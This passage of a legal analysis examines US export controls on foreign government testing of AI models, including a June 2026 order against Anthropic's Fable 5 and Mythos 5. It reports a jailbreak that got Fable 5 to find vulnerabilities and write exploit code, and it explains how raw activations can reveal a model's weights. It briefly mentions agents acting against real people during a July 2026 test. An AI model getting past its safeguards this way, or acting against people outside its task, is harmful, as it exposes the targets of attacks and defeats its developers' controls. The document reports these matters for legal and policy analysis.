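It is also somewhat unclear who would be exporting the answer. In 2009 BIS said that when a cloud customer exports the results of its own computing, the provider is generally not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. A developer could argue the same about answers that AISI requests, but its case would be weaker than a cloud provider's because its own model produced the content and it chose to give AISI access.

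### Three kinds of access

#### Ordinary queries from London

Suppose AISI sends 20,000 prompts to an unreleased model with its normal safeguards on. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and almost all the answers are harmless or refusals. Under BIS's published positions, the developer has not exported the model. If one answer contained controlled technology, the developer might have exported that answer, but this would not make the other 19,999 controlled.

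This argument also applies to unreleased models. The encryption programs in the 2014 opinion were restricted, and foreign governments could still use them on an American server. The argument depends on whether the tester receives the model, and a tester who queries an unreleased model receives no more of it than a paying customer would after launch.

Apart from the access itself, a provider can export technology by sending a customer non-public manuals or giving technical advice on how to use its system, as BIS noted in 2009. A developer that explains its private testing interface to AISI may therefore be exporting technology. Under the ordinary rules, the explanation would very likely need no license for Britain, but an order covering the model's technology could also cover the explanation.

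#### A version without safeguards

A helpful-only model reveals no more of its weights than the standard version, so the argument about release is the same, but the argument about answers is much stronger. With the safeguards on, a developer can say it doesn't expect the model to give out controlled information. When the developer removes them so that AISI can ask about pathogens or cyberattacks, it may know that some answers will probably contain information the safeguards would have withheld.

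Even so, not every answer is an export that needs a license. An answer might be wrong or merely repeat a textbook. Whether an answer about weapons needs a license depends on its content and on whether the EAR or ITAR applies. A developer could reduce the risk of an unlicensed export by keeping the transcripts of the most sensitive tests in the United States and sending only scores, but AISI's staff could not then read those answers from London.

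BIS's exception for weapons-related services covers chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world, but only if the provider knows that its service will directly assist in developing, producing, stockpiling or using them. A British government test of whether a model could help a terrorist is meant to help prevent this. Giving the same unprotected model to a customer that the developer knew was making such a weapon could break the law even if no export took place.

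#### Internal activations and fine-tuning

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing a prompt. Testers want them because they can show things that the final answer doesn't, such as signs that the model has recognized a test. The argument that remote use is not an export is weakest when testers receive activations, because sufficiently detailed activations can reveal the model's weights.

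For example, many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce another list, *y*:

*y = Wx*

A tester who can read both *x* and *y* can treat *W* as the unknown in a set of simultaneous equations. If *x* contains 10,000 numbers, 10,000 sufficiently varied examples are in principle enough to work out all of *W*, apart from rounding errors. Each word or part of a word that the model reads can supply an example, so one long document might be enough for that step. This method recovers the original weights, whereas distillation produces a different model with similar abilities.

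A developer that sent raw activations from throughout the model to London could therefore be revealing the weights, even if nobody there had yet calculated them. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both treat the weights as technology, so BIS would have a reasonable argument that this was an export. The argument would be much weaker if AISI could see only a few measurements, or the results of an analysis that ran on the developer's servers. The AI Diffusion Rule's limits on interfaces to the weights were meant to prevent leaks of this kind.

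Remote fine-tuning usually reveals less. AISI would upload training examples, the developer's servers would adjust the weights, and AISI would then query the adjusted model. This resembles the arrangement in the 2014 opinion, since data goes in and results come out while the program stays where it is. But if AISI downloaded the adjusted weights, or even a small file of changes to them, the developer would be sending part of a model abroad. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, and the adjusted model's answers then raise the same problem as those of a helpful-only model.

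Some testers might instead get a login to a research system that holds the weights. Under BIS's reasoning about passwords, providing the login would not release the weights, but using it to copy them would. If the developer expected a tester to copy the weights, it would need any authorization required to send them itself. At present, it probably needs none to send an ordinary model's weights to a British institute.

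### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clear power over remote use. The *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the government control "remote access" alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item physically located elsewhere, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

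BIS could then require a license for remote access without having to show that anyone had exported or released anything. The bill would also extend the penalties for export violations to people who provide unlawful access. The definition includes negligent access, but the bill would not lower the intent required for a criminal conviction. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, but the committees could not block the rules.

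Under the measure, the Secretary would first have to make the finding about risk, and BIS would have to decide which items and users needed a license for remote access. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) makes the process sound more automatic by describing the measure as prohibiting foreign entities from getting remote access to controlled items without a license.

The bill's supporters have mostly talked about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but its text covers any "item", which in export law includes software and technology as well as hardware. A model on a server would therefore qualify. A developer might argue that a user who sees only answers has no access to the model itself. This argument would be weaker than under the present rules, because the bill's definition refers to the risk from using an item, and people who query a model are using it in the ordinary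 sense of the word.

The bill could therefore apply to foreign testers, because export law counts foreign governments as foreign persons and the bill has no exemption for allies or safety testing. The risk finding concerns the item rather than the user, so a finding that a model was dangerous in Chinese hands could also allow a license requirement for AISI. BIS could exempt Britain, and would probably have good reason to, but the developer would then depend on BIS's decision rather than on the argument that remote use is not an export. A British official visiting San Francisco could also need a license if the model ran on a server in Virginia.

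The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* lists a companion bill in the same committee, which Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. The House bill was still in committee in August, and there is no sign that the Senate has acted since. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts soon.

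Rozenshtein takes the House's vote as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use, because members would otherwise have had little need for the bill. The vote is only weak evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 reveals little about what Congress meant in 2018. Members were still describing remote access to chips as a gap two weeks after the order to Anthropic, when Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a separate Cloud Security Act. IANS (2026) reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* that this bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce.

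### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS's November 2026 rule doesn't require a license to query a model from London, although it has "remote access" in its title. Its license requirements apply to shipments of chips, mainly to data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. No member of the international testing network is in any of those countries.

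The rule might affect some uses of models indirectly. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, which suggests it thinks running software for a Chinese company can count as supplying it with computing power. The rule might therefore affect a foreign data centre that ran an American model for Chinese companies on a very large scale, but it would not affect a few British officials testing a model on an American server.

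The rule makes BIS's older opinions a little less dependable. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), thinks it narrows BIS's traditional position on remote use without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster says BIS made contestable claims in the rule about whether earlier remote access by Chinese companies was legal. In May 2026, BIS's public list, *Advisory Opinions*, still included the 2009 and 2014 opinions but had none about AI models. A developer that wants more certainty before giving a foreign institute unusually deep access could ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

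## License orders to a single developer: the Anthropic directive of June 2026

BIS gives opinions when companies ask for them, but it can also act first by sending a company an "is informed" letter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to require a license before any foreign person could have Anthropic's two newest models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on the requirement's legality.

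### How an "is informed" letter works

Many of the EAR's controls on dangerous end uses apply only if the exporter knows where its product will end up. BIS can remove that condition by notifying the exporter by letter that it sees an unacceptable risk. The exporter needs a license from the moment it gets the letter, even if it thinks BIS is wrong.

BIS can send these letters privately. The departments that review license applications don't have to sign off on them, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026).

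BIS had used the letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned dealings with specific buyers, and BIS often followed them with public rules. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, and BIS published general controls on advanced chips that October.

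A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a nearly identical product can keep selling unless BIS sends it a letter too.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence program.

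Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* has the most detailed summary of its terms. Anthropic needed a license to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement had no end date. Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's usual online system. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

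A foreign person here means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, as well as foreign companies and governments, so the order covered an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa. This was unusually strict. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) that the Biden administration had generally exempted deemed exports from its controls on emerging technology because of the effect on American businesses. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a restriction might lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

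Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed online, as it said that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### The dispute over the safeguards

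The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Lutnick's letter didn't mention any of this, as Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* noted. He instead cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

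David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller version of the government's case. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarizes, the jailbreak could help someone build a working cyber weapon, and the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials also worried that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

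Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have published any tests that contradict Anthropic's results.

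Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon. When a member asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release.

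Kessler and Anthropic could both be right, because safeguards can be very strong and still be inadequate. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more protection, so someone who found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, would have something close to an unprotected Mythos 5. Nobody had found one by the end of June, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. This risk is a serious argument for caution, but it is also an argument against releasing any very capable model to the public. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

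Some observers suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a security risk. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly celebrated the June order. But later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, so officials weren't worried only about Anthropic.

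### The letters of June 26 and June 30

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly lifted the order. His letter of June 26 let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported.

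The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Anthropic still needed a license, at least as Commerce understood the law, to give Fable 5 to a British government tester, even though a French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining requirements on June 30. In return, Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane complained that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented a company that sued over the order, but the passage it quotes from the letter is very open-ended.

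Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but stopped harmless coding work more often than before.

| From | What Anthropic needed a license for | Who could use the models in practice |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | No special requirement | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| June 12 | Supplying either model to any foreign person | No customers |
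| June 26 | The same, except Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own | Fable 5: no customers. Mythos 5: the listed US organisations |
| June 30 | No special requirement | Fable 5: the public, from July 1. Mythos 5: approved US organisations, with others under discussion |

The last row matters most for foreign governments. By June 30 Anthropic no longer needed a special license to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner, but it was still "coordinating" with the US government over which international partners could have it. It also promised "designated government partners" early access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It made these promises to the US government and announced nothing similar for foreign institutes.

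### Section 744.22 and military intelligence

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and lawyers doubted that either one supported such a broad order.

The first is BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, a section of the EAR that requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that an item is for military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia or Venezuela. The section also covers countries under the tightest US embargoes, and the intelligence services it lists include those of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a license by letter for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to any of these countries' military intelligence.

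The section defines a "military-intelligence end user" as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. It defines a "military-intelligence end use" as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain listed military items in support of such an organisation. A GRU officer who used Fable 5 to break into a company's network would clearly be a covered user, but the break-in might not be a covered use.

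The order went far beyond these countries and applied to every foreign person, including those in Canada, Japan and Britain. Harvard Law Review found the choice of section 744.22 odd for this reason, and also noted that Lutnick hadn't explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it knew of no precedent for using those grounds to require a license for every foreign person.

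The risk of diversion is a reasonable argument for a broad order covering a public chatbot, but a poor one for including AISI, a known government body that is very unlikely to be a front. A GRU officer could open an online account through a front company in London, and Anthropic had admitted that it couldn't check nationality, so a narrower order might have achieved little. However, the officer could also borrow an American's account.

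Section 744.22 would also have made it hard for AISI to get a license. BIS reviews applications under the section with a presumption of denial wherever the recipient is, so a British safety laboratory would have faced the same presumption as a Chinese company, though officials could have overridden it for a close ally. The section's only license exception covers US government agencies, not cooperating foreign governments.

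### Section 4817(b)(1) and emerging technology

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and isn't limited to particular countries. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows "interim controls", such as telling a person that they need a license to export, which is very close to what Lutnick did. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

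But the power covers only technology that the government has already identified under subsection (a). The identification process must involve several departments, take into account how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would be effective, and include a public comment period.

BIS named artificial intelligence as a candidate in 2018 and asked for comments then. The department could argue that it didn't need to do this again for each new model. But naming a broad candidate isn't the same as identifying a technology, and there is no sign that the government ever completed the process for models like these. Kessler's testimony doesn't help much here, because he was explaining why "is informed" letters in general don't need the approval that licenses do, and section 4817 has its own interagency requirement.

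Section 4817 also limits what the Secretary can do once a technology is on the list. In choosing the level of control, the Secretary must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. The Secretary must at least require a license for embargoed countries. Congress seems to have expected controls that varied by country, though it didn't forbid a worldwide one. The Secretary also can't use the section to control certain "informational materials", a category that protects the free exchange of books, films and similar works. It is an open question whether a model or its answers belong in that category.

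Mayer Brown raised the more basic problem that the letter didn't identify anything Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for, so it was unclear why they counted as "technology." The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights specifically, while Lutnick's order was the first to treat a whole model as controlled technology.

Citing both provisions doesn't obviously fix the weaknesses of either. Section 744.22 lets BIS act at once, but only against military intelligence in certain countries. Section 4817 could justify a worldwide control, but it first requires an identification process that seems not to have happened. And if remote use isn't an export, the order may never have restricted ordinary access to the models. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, made this point on X and called the letter badly drafted. Anthropic still cut off access, as most companies probably would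 if they had 90 minutes to decide and were threatened with prosecution.

BIS could have taken a more public route. Mayer Brown suggests ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control but has not yet given a permanent entry. BIS could use it to publish technical thresholds for every developer, so companies would know in advance which models worried the government.

### Questions in Congress and a lawsuit

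On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, set out in Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, whether the department had followed the process in section 4817, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. They asked for answers by June 26. The department doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

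Kessler answered a few of the questions when he testified in July. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and argued that the law didn't require one. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in the President's executive order of June 2. That order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the US government early access to new models, and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Developers could reasonably question how voluntary the arrangement was after Kessler linked it to BIS's power to restrict their models.

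Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had a contractual right to use it. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that the models and their answers were protected informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

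The case could well have clarified the law. The Act shields most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a court would probably have had to focus on whether the department had exceeded its statutory authority. But Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. The department can therefore use the same legal theory against another developer, because the case ended without a ruling against that theory.

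### What happened to foreign governments

AISI had done at least some of its work on Fable 5 before the order arrived, so the order didn't stop Britain from testing the model before its public release. Anthropic named AISI among the groups that had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also reported that the US and the UK had reviewed the model before release.

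AISI most likely lost access to both models on June 12. It is a foreign person under the EAR, and nobody has reported an exemption for governments or safety testing. The annex of June 26 seems to have included only US institutions. But neither Anthropic nor AISI appears to have confirmed that AISI lost access. Anthropic announced that it had shut the models down for customers, and government testers often have separate arrangements. Anthropic could in theory have kept AISI's access open, at considerable risk, by arguing that remote use isn't an export.

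Eighteen days without the models would mainly have affected follow-up work. During that time, Anthropic worked closely with the US government to build its new classifier, and CAISI tested the result. Anthropic's account of the fix doesn't mention AISI, although the two institutes had often tested Anthropic's safeguards together. This omission may be the closest thing to evidence that AISI missed a test, but it is weak, since AISI might have checked the classifier later or without announcing it.

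Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists foreign safety institutes among those whose access the US restricted, but doesn't name any that had to abandon a test. The first report that Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing came in September and concerned Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The June order was no longer in force by then.

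#### Britain's request for an exemption

The British government spent the weekend after the order trying to regain access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The quotation comes from a single anonymous source, but Britain evidently didn't get one, since its access returned only when everyone else's did.

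The request seems to have been for British access in general. Hospitals, banks and government researchers had been using Fable 5, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of the consequences for national defence. Reports of the lobbying don't mention a separate request for AISI, though an exemption for one government laboratory might have been easier to get than one for a whole country.

#### The EU's interrupted access

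According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later because of the order. Chatham House wrote on July 2 that the EU had "presumably" regained it. That was probably too optimistic for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had said two days earlier that it was still discussing international partners with the US government.

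It's also unclear which model the EU lost. Anthropic had first released a version of Mythos in April, and the June order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If the offer was for the earlier version, the order didn't legally prevent it. Chatham House also doesn't say the offer was for safety tests by the EU AI Office. European agencies also wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, still didn't have Mythos 5.1 in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

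The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France a few days after the order, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the meeting was inconclusive. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thought some of the European alarm was misplaced. He argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might have been mistaken or disproportionate but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. American customers also lost access, which supports this reading. A European institute would have lost the models whatever the order's intent.

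#### The meeting in Seoul

Representatives of several national AI safety institutes met in Seoul in July. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said afterwards that the restrictions on Mythos had unsettled them (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). He also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

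Kim's remarks are good evidence that the institutes were alarmed, but he described no specific test that any of them had lost. The delegates' main request, a fairly modest one, was that the US government share relevant information with them before taking similar action again. An "is informed" letter makes this difficult because BIS has to notify only the company receiving it.

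## Evaluation data as controlled technical information

The order against Anthropic restricted two named models. A developer can also need a license to send test records abroad even if the model that produced them is unrestricted, because US export law controls some information by its content. Most test records contain no such information. Those that do come mainly from tests on weapons and hacking, the tests foreign government institutes care about most.

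### Control by content

BIS's definition of technology covers information in any form, including conversations, photographs, formulae and tables. ITAR's definition of technical data also depends on the content, not the author. Under either regime, a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a listed item is therefore subject to the same rules as an engineer's memo. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of a missile guidance schematic, which is equally dangerous whether it appears in a chat window or a leaked document.

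Answers that only repeat public information are generally outside both regimes. An answer doesn't count as public just because it came from a public chatbot, since only one user received it. ITAR's exclusion for public information is harder to meet than the EAR's because it covers only information that reached the public through certain listed channels, such as bookshops and public libraries. A page on an open website could therefore be outside the EAR and still fall under ITAR.

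An expert can take hours to determine whether a single passage is controlled, according to Just Security. At two hours per run, one person would need about six weeks to review the 122 runs from AISI's July 2026 exercise, though many runs would probably need only a glance.

### Prompts, transcripts, gradings and scores

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, December 2025), an article by three lawyers, describes what a biological test of an AI model involves. Testers may give the model a long task that includes designing genetic sequences and drafting laboratory protocols, ask it short questions, or talk to it at length about how an attacker might proceed. They also record how easily they got past its safeguards. The article argues that the prompts, testing protocols and final reports could all contain controlled information.

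The risk varies a lot between these parts. A short question usually reveals little, but a specialist's prompt may include part of a real procedure. Its answer key is even more sensitive, because an expert wrote it to be correct.

A transcript is sensitive mainly if the model's answers are correct, because it's hard to argue that a procedure that doesn't work is "necessary" to produce anything. But the developer may not know whether a procedure works until an expert has checked it, and the expert's comments can be more sensitive than the transcript. If a virologist writes that one step would fail and explains what to do instead, the model's useless answer and the comment may together make a useful one.

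Scores are probably safe to share in every field, because knowing that a model answered 62% of the questions correctly doesn't help anyone make anything. The main exception is a question-by-question breakdown of a multiple-choice test, which can reveal the right answers to a recipient who already has the questions. Summaries about as detailed as a public system card are probably safe too, but a report that quotes the model's best answers is as sensitive as those answers.

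### Biological and chemical agents

BIS's control list names dozens of pathogens and toxins, and the EAR also control information on how to produce them. BIS's *Part 742* refers to technology for their "production and/or disposal". An explanation of how to recognize or treat a disease generally isn't production technology, even if the pathogen that causes it is on the list.

Bloomfield and colleagues think the EAR could also reach methods for modifying pathogens or turning them into weapons. A note to the regulations' definition of technology gives this view some support. Under the note, changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, and information about the changed design is technology for developing or producing the new item. A transcript about altering a listed virus could therefore be controlled even if it doesn't explain how to grow the original.

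Whether a developer needs a license to share this information depends mainly on whether the recipient's country belongs to the Australia Group, whose members keep common control lists to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The group has 43 members, including the United States and every EU country. Of the ten members of the international testing network, only Singapore and Kenya do not belong to the group.

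A developer generally needs no license to send pathogen production technology to an Australia Group country. BIS required a license for every destination until December 8, 2023, about a month after Britain set up AISI. BIS's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) explains that it dropped the requirement for the group's members because they all have effective export controls. The licenses had also achieved very little, since in 2021 BIS approved about 1,000 applications to export these items to member countries and denied none.

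BIS kept the worldwide license requirement for the toxins ricin and saxitoxin because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A developer still needs a license to send Britain information on producing either toxin, even though BIS generally eased controls on Britain in April 2024.

The EAR treat many chemical weapon ingredients similarly. A developer can share information on producing these ingredients, or on designing a plant to make them, with Australia Group countries without a license. Finished weapons often fall under ITAR instead. The control list, as reproduced by eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, refers readers to ITAR for chemical warfare agents. A transcript about a nerve agent is therefore more likely to fall under ITAR than one about a natural virus.

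For both kinds of test, the answer keys, the accurate transcripts and the experts' corrections are the parts most likely to need a license. A developer could probably still tell any of the institutes that its model gave workable production advice in 12 of 40 attempts, as long as it left out the advice itself.

### Cyber intrusion tools

The EAR's controls on hacking cover the systems that generate or control "intrusion software" and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself, as the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains. If a model writes a working attack during a test, the attack code may fall outside these controls while the model's explanation of how it developed the code falls within them. Any special tools that the testers built to launch and control attacks might also be covered.

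BIS doesn't control technology for developing intrusion software when people exchange it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and these two exclusions protect much of the ordinary work of fixing software. HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) quotes both definitions. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information with the people responsible for dealing with an incident.

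These exclusions cover only some of what testers do. If a model finds a flaw in a British company's software, the American developer can report it to that company under the first exclusion. If the developer sends the same details to AISI to show how capable the model is, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the purpose isn't to fix the software and AISI isn't responsible for fixing it. A discussion with AISI about a flaw in the model's own safeguards fits better, since the developer is responsible for repairing those.

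When neither exclusion applies, a developer can usually rely on License Exception ACE. eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* covers intrusion tools and related technology, but generally not exports to government bodies, including government research institutes, in countries that BIS places in Group D, which includes China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, no member of the testing network is in that group. A developer could therefore use ACE to send the same cyber test logs to London, Tokyo, Singapore and Nairobi without applying for a license.

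A developer can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission. Testing on AISI's own isolated machines doesn't breach this condition. The July 2026 incident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, complicates this a little. An accident wouldn't by itself put the developer in breach, because the condition concerns what the developer had reason to know when it sent the item. But a developer sending AISI controlled attack tools today would be wise to ask first how AISI keeps its tests off the live internet.

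Cyber records are therefore fairly easy to share with allied governments. A list of the tasks a model completed, or the time it took, needs no exception. Detailed agent logs, an expert's notes on how to make an attack work, and the attack tools might need one.

### Nuclear technology

Nuclear test records can fall under more than one agency's rules. BIS controls listed goods and technology that have ordinary uses but could also help someone make a nuclear explosive. A developer can send most of these items without a license to members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate set of countries with common nuclear export rules. The group includes Britain and Japan but not Singapore or Kenya. Some items need a license only for a shorter list of countries, which includes neither Singapore nor Kenya.

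The Department of Energy separately regulates American help for foreign nuclear programs under 10 CFR Part 810, which can cover information about enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel or designing reactors. Depending on the information and the country, a general authorization may be enough, or the developer may need specific approval from the Secretary of Energy. A BIS license doesn't replace that approval. A long conversation with a model could easily cover subjects regulated by different agencies, so a developer has to work out which agency is responsible for each part of a transcript.

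Information about the design of nuclear weapons can be classified under the Atomic Energy Act no matter who wrote it, and a developer would then need more than an export license to share it.

Textbook questions about reactor physics, and the model's textbook answers to them, are probably safe to send anywhere in the network. Specialist prompts, accurate transcripts and expert corrections about enrichment or weapons are not. Scores on those specialist prompts are probably safe, as is a summary that lists only the general topics the model handled well.

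### Military information under ITAR

Besides conventional weapons, ITAR covers biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, though not general scientific principles about them. During a test, it is hard to tell whether ITAR or the EAR applies. BIS's pathogen entry includes enhanced and modified strains but refers readers to ITAR for certain modified agents. A model might start by discussing a natural virus, which is BIS's responsibility, and a few questions later suggest a change that brings the answer under ITAR. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponize anthrax might need State Department approval.

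#### The Law Reform Institute's trial

The Law Reform Institute, an American legal research group, tested whether public models already produce information of this kind, and Just Security published the results. The institute worked with an ITAR expert who had helped the State Department decide which items the regulations cover. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of the US Munitions List, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

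The trial is good evidence that the problem is real, but it reveals little about the problem's size. The institute described the trial as a proof of concept, not a benchmark. It didn't build any of the items to check whether the models' instructions worked. Outsiders can't easily repeat the trial because the institute withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the controls. The State Department hasn't ruled on any of the answers, and an official might disagree with the institute's expert about some of them.

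The results are probably too low because the tests didn't use jailbreaks, and a determined attacker would get more out of the same models. A helpful-only model, which foreign testers often use, might also give more of this information without jailbreaks.

The trial also gives a reason to expect officials to be lenient about the sharing of test records. If anyone with an account can get ITAR data from a public chatbot, it would make little sense to start enforcing the rules with a British safety laboratory's transcripts. However, this isn't a legal defence.

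### One transcript, four countries

Suppose an American developer tests a helpful-only model and gets an accurate, unpublished explanation of how to produce a pathogen on BIS's list. The developer wants to email the transcript to the government institutes of Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya.

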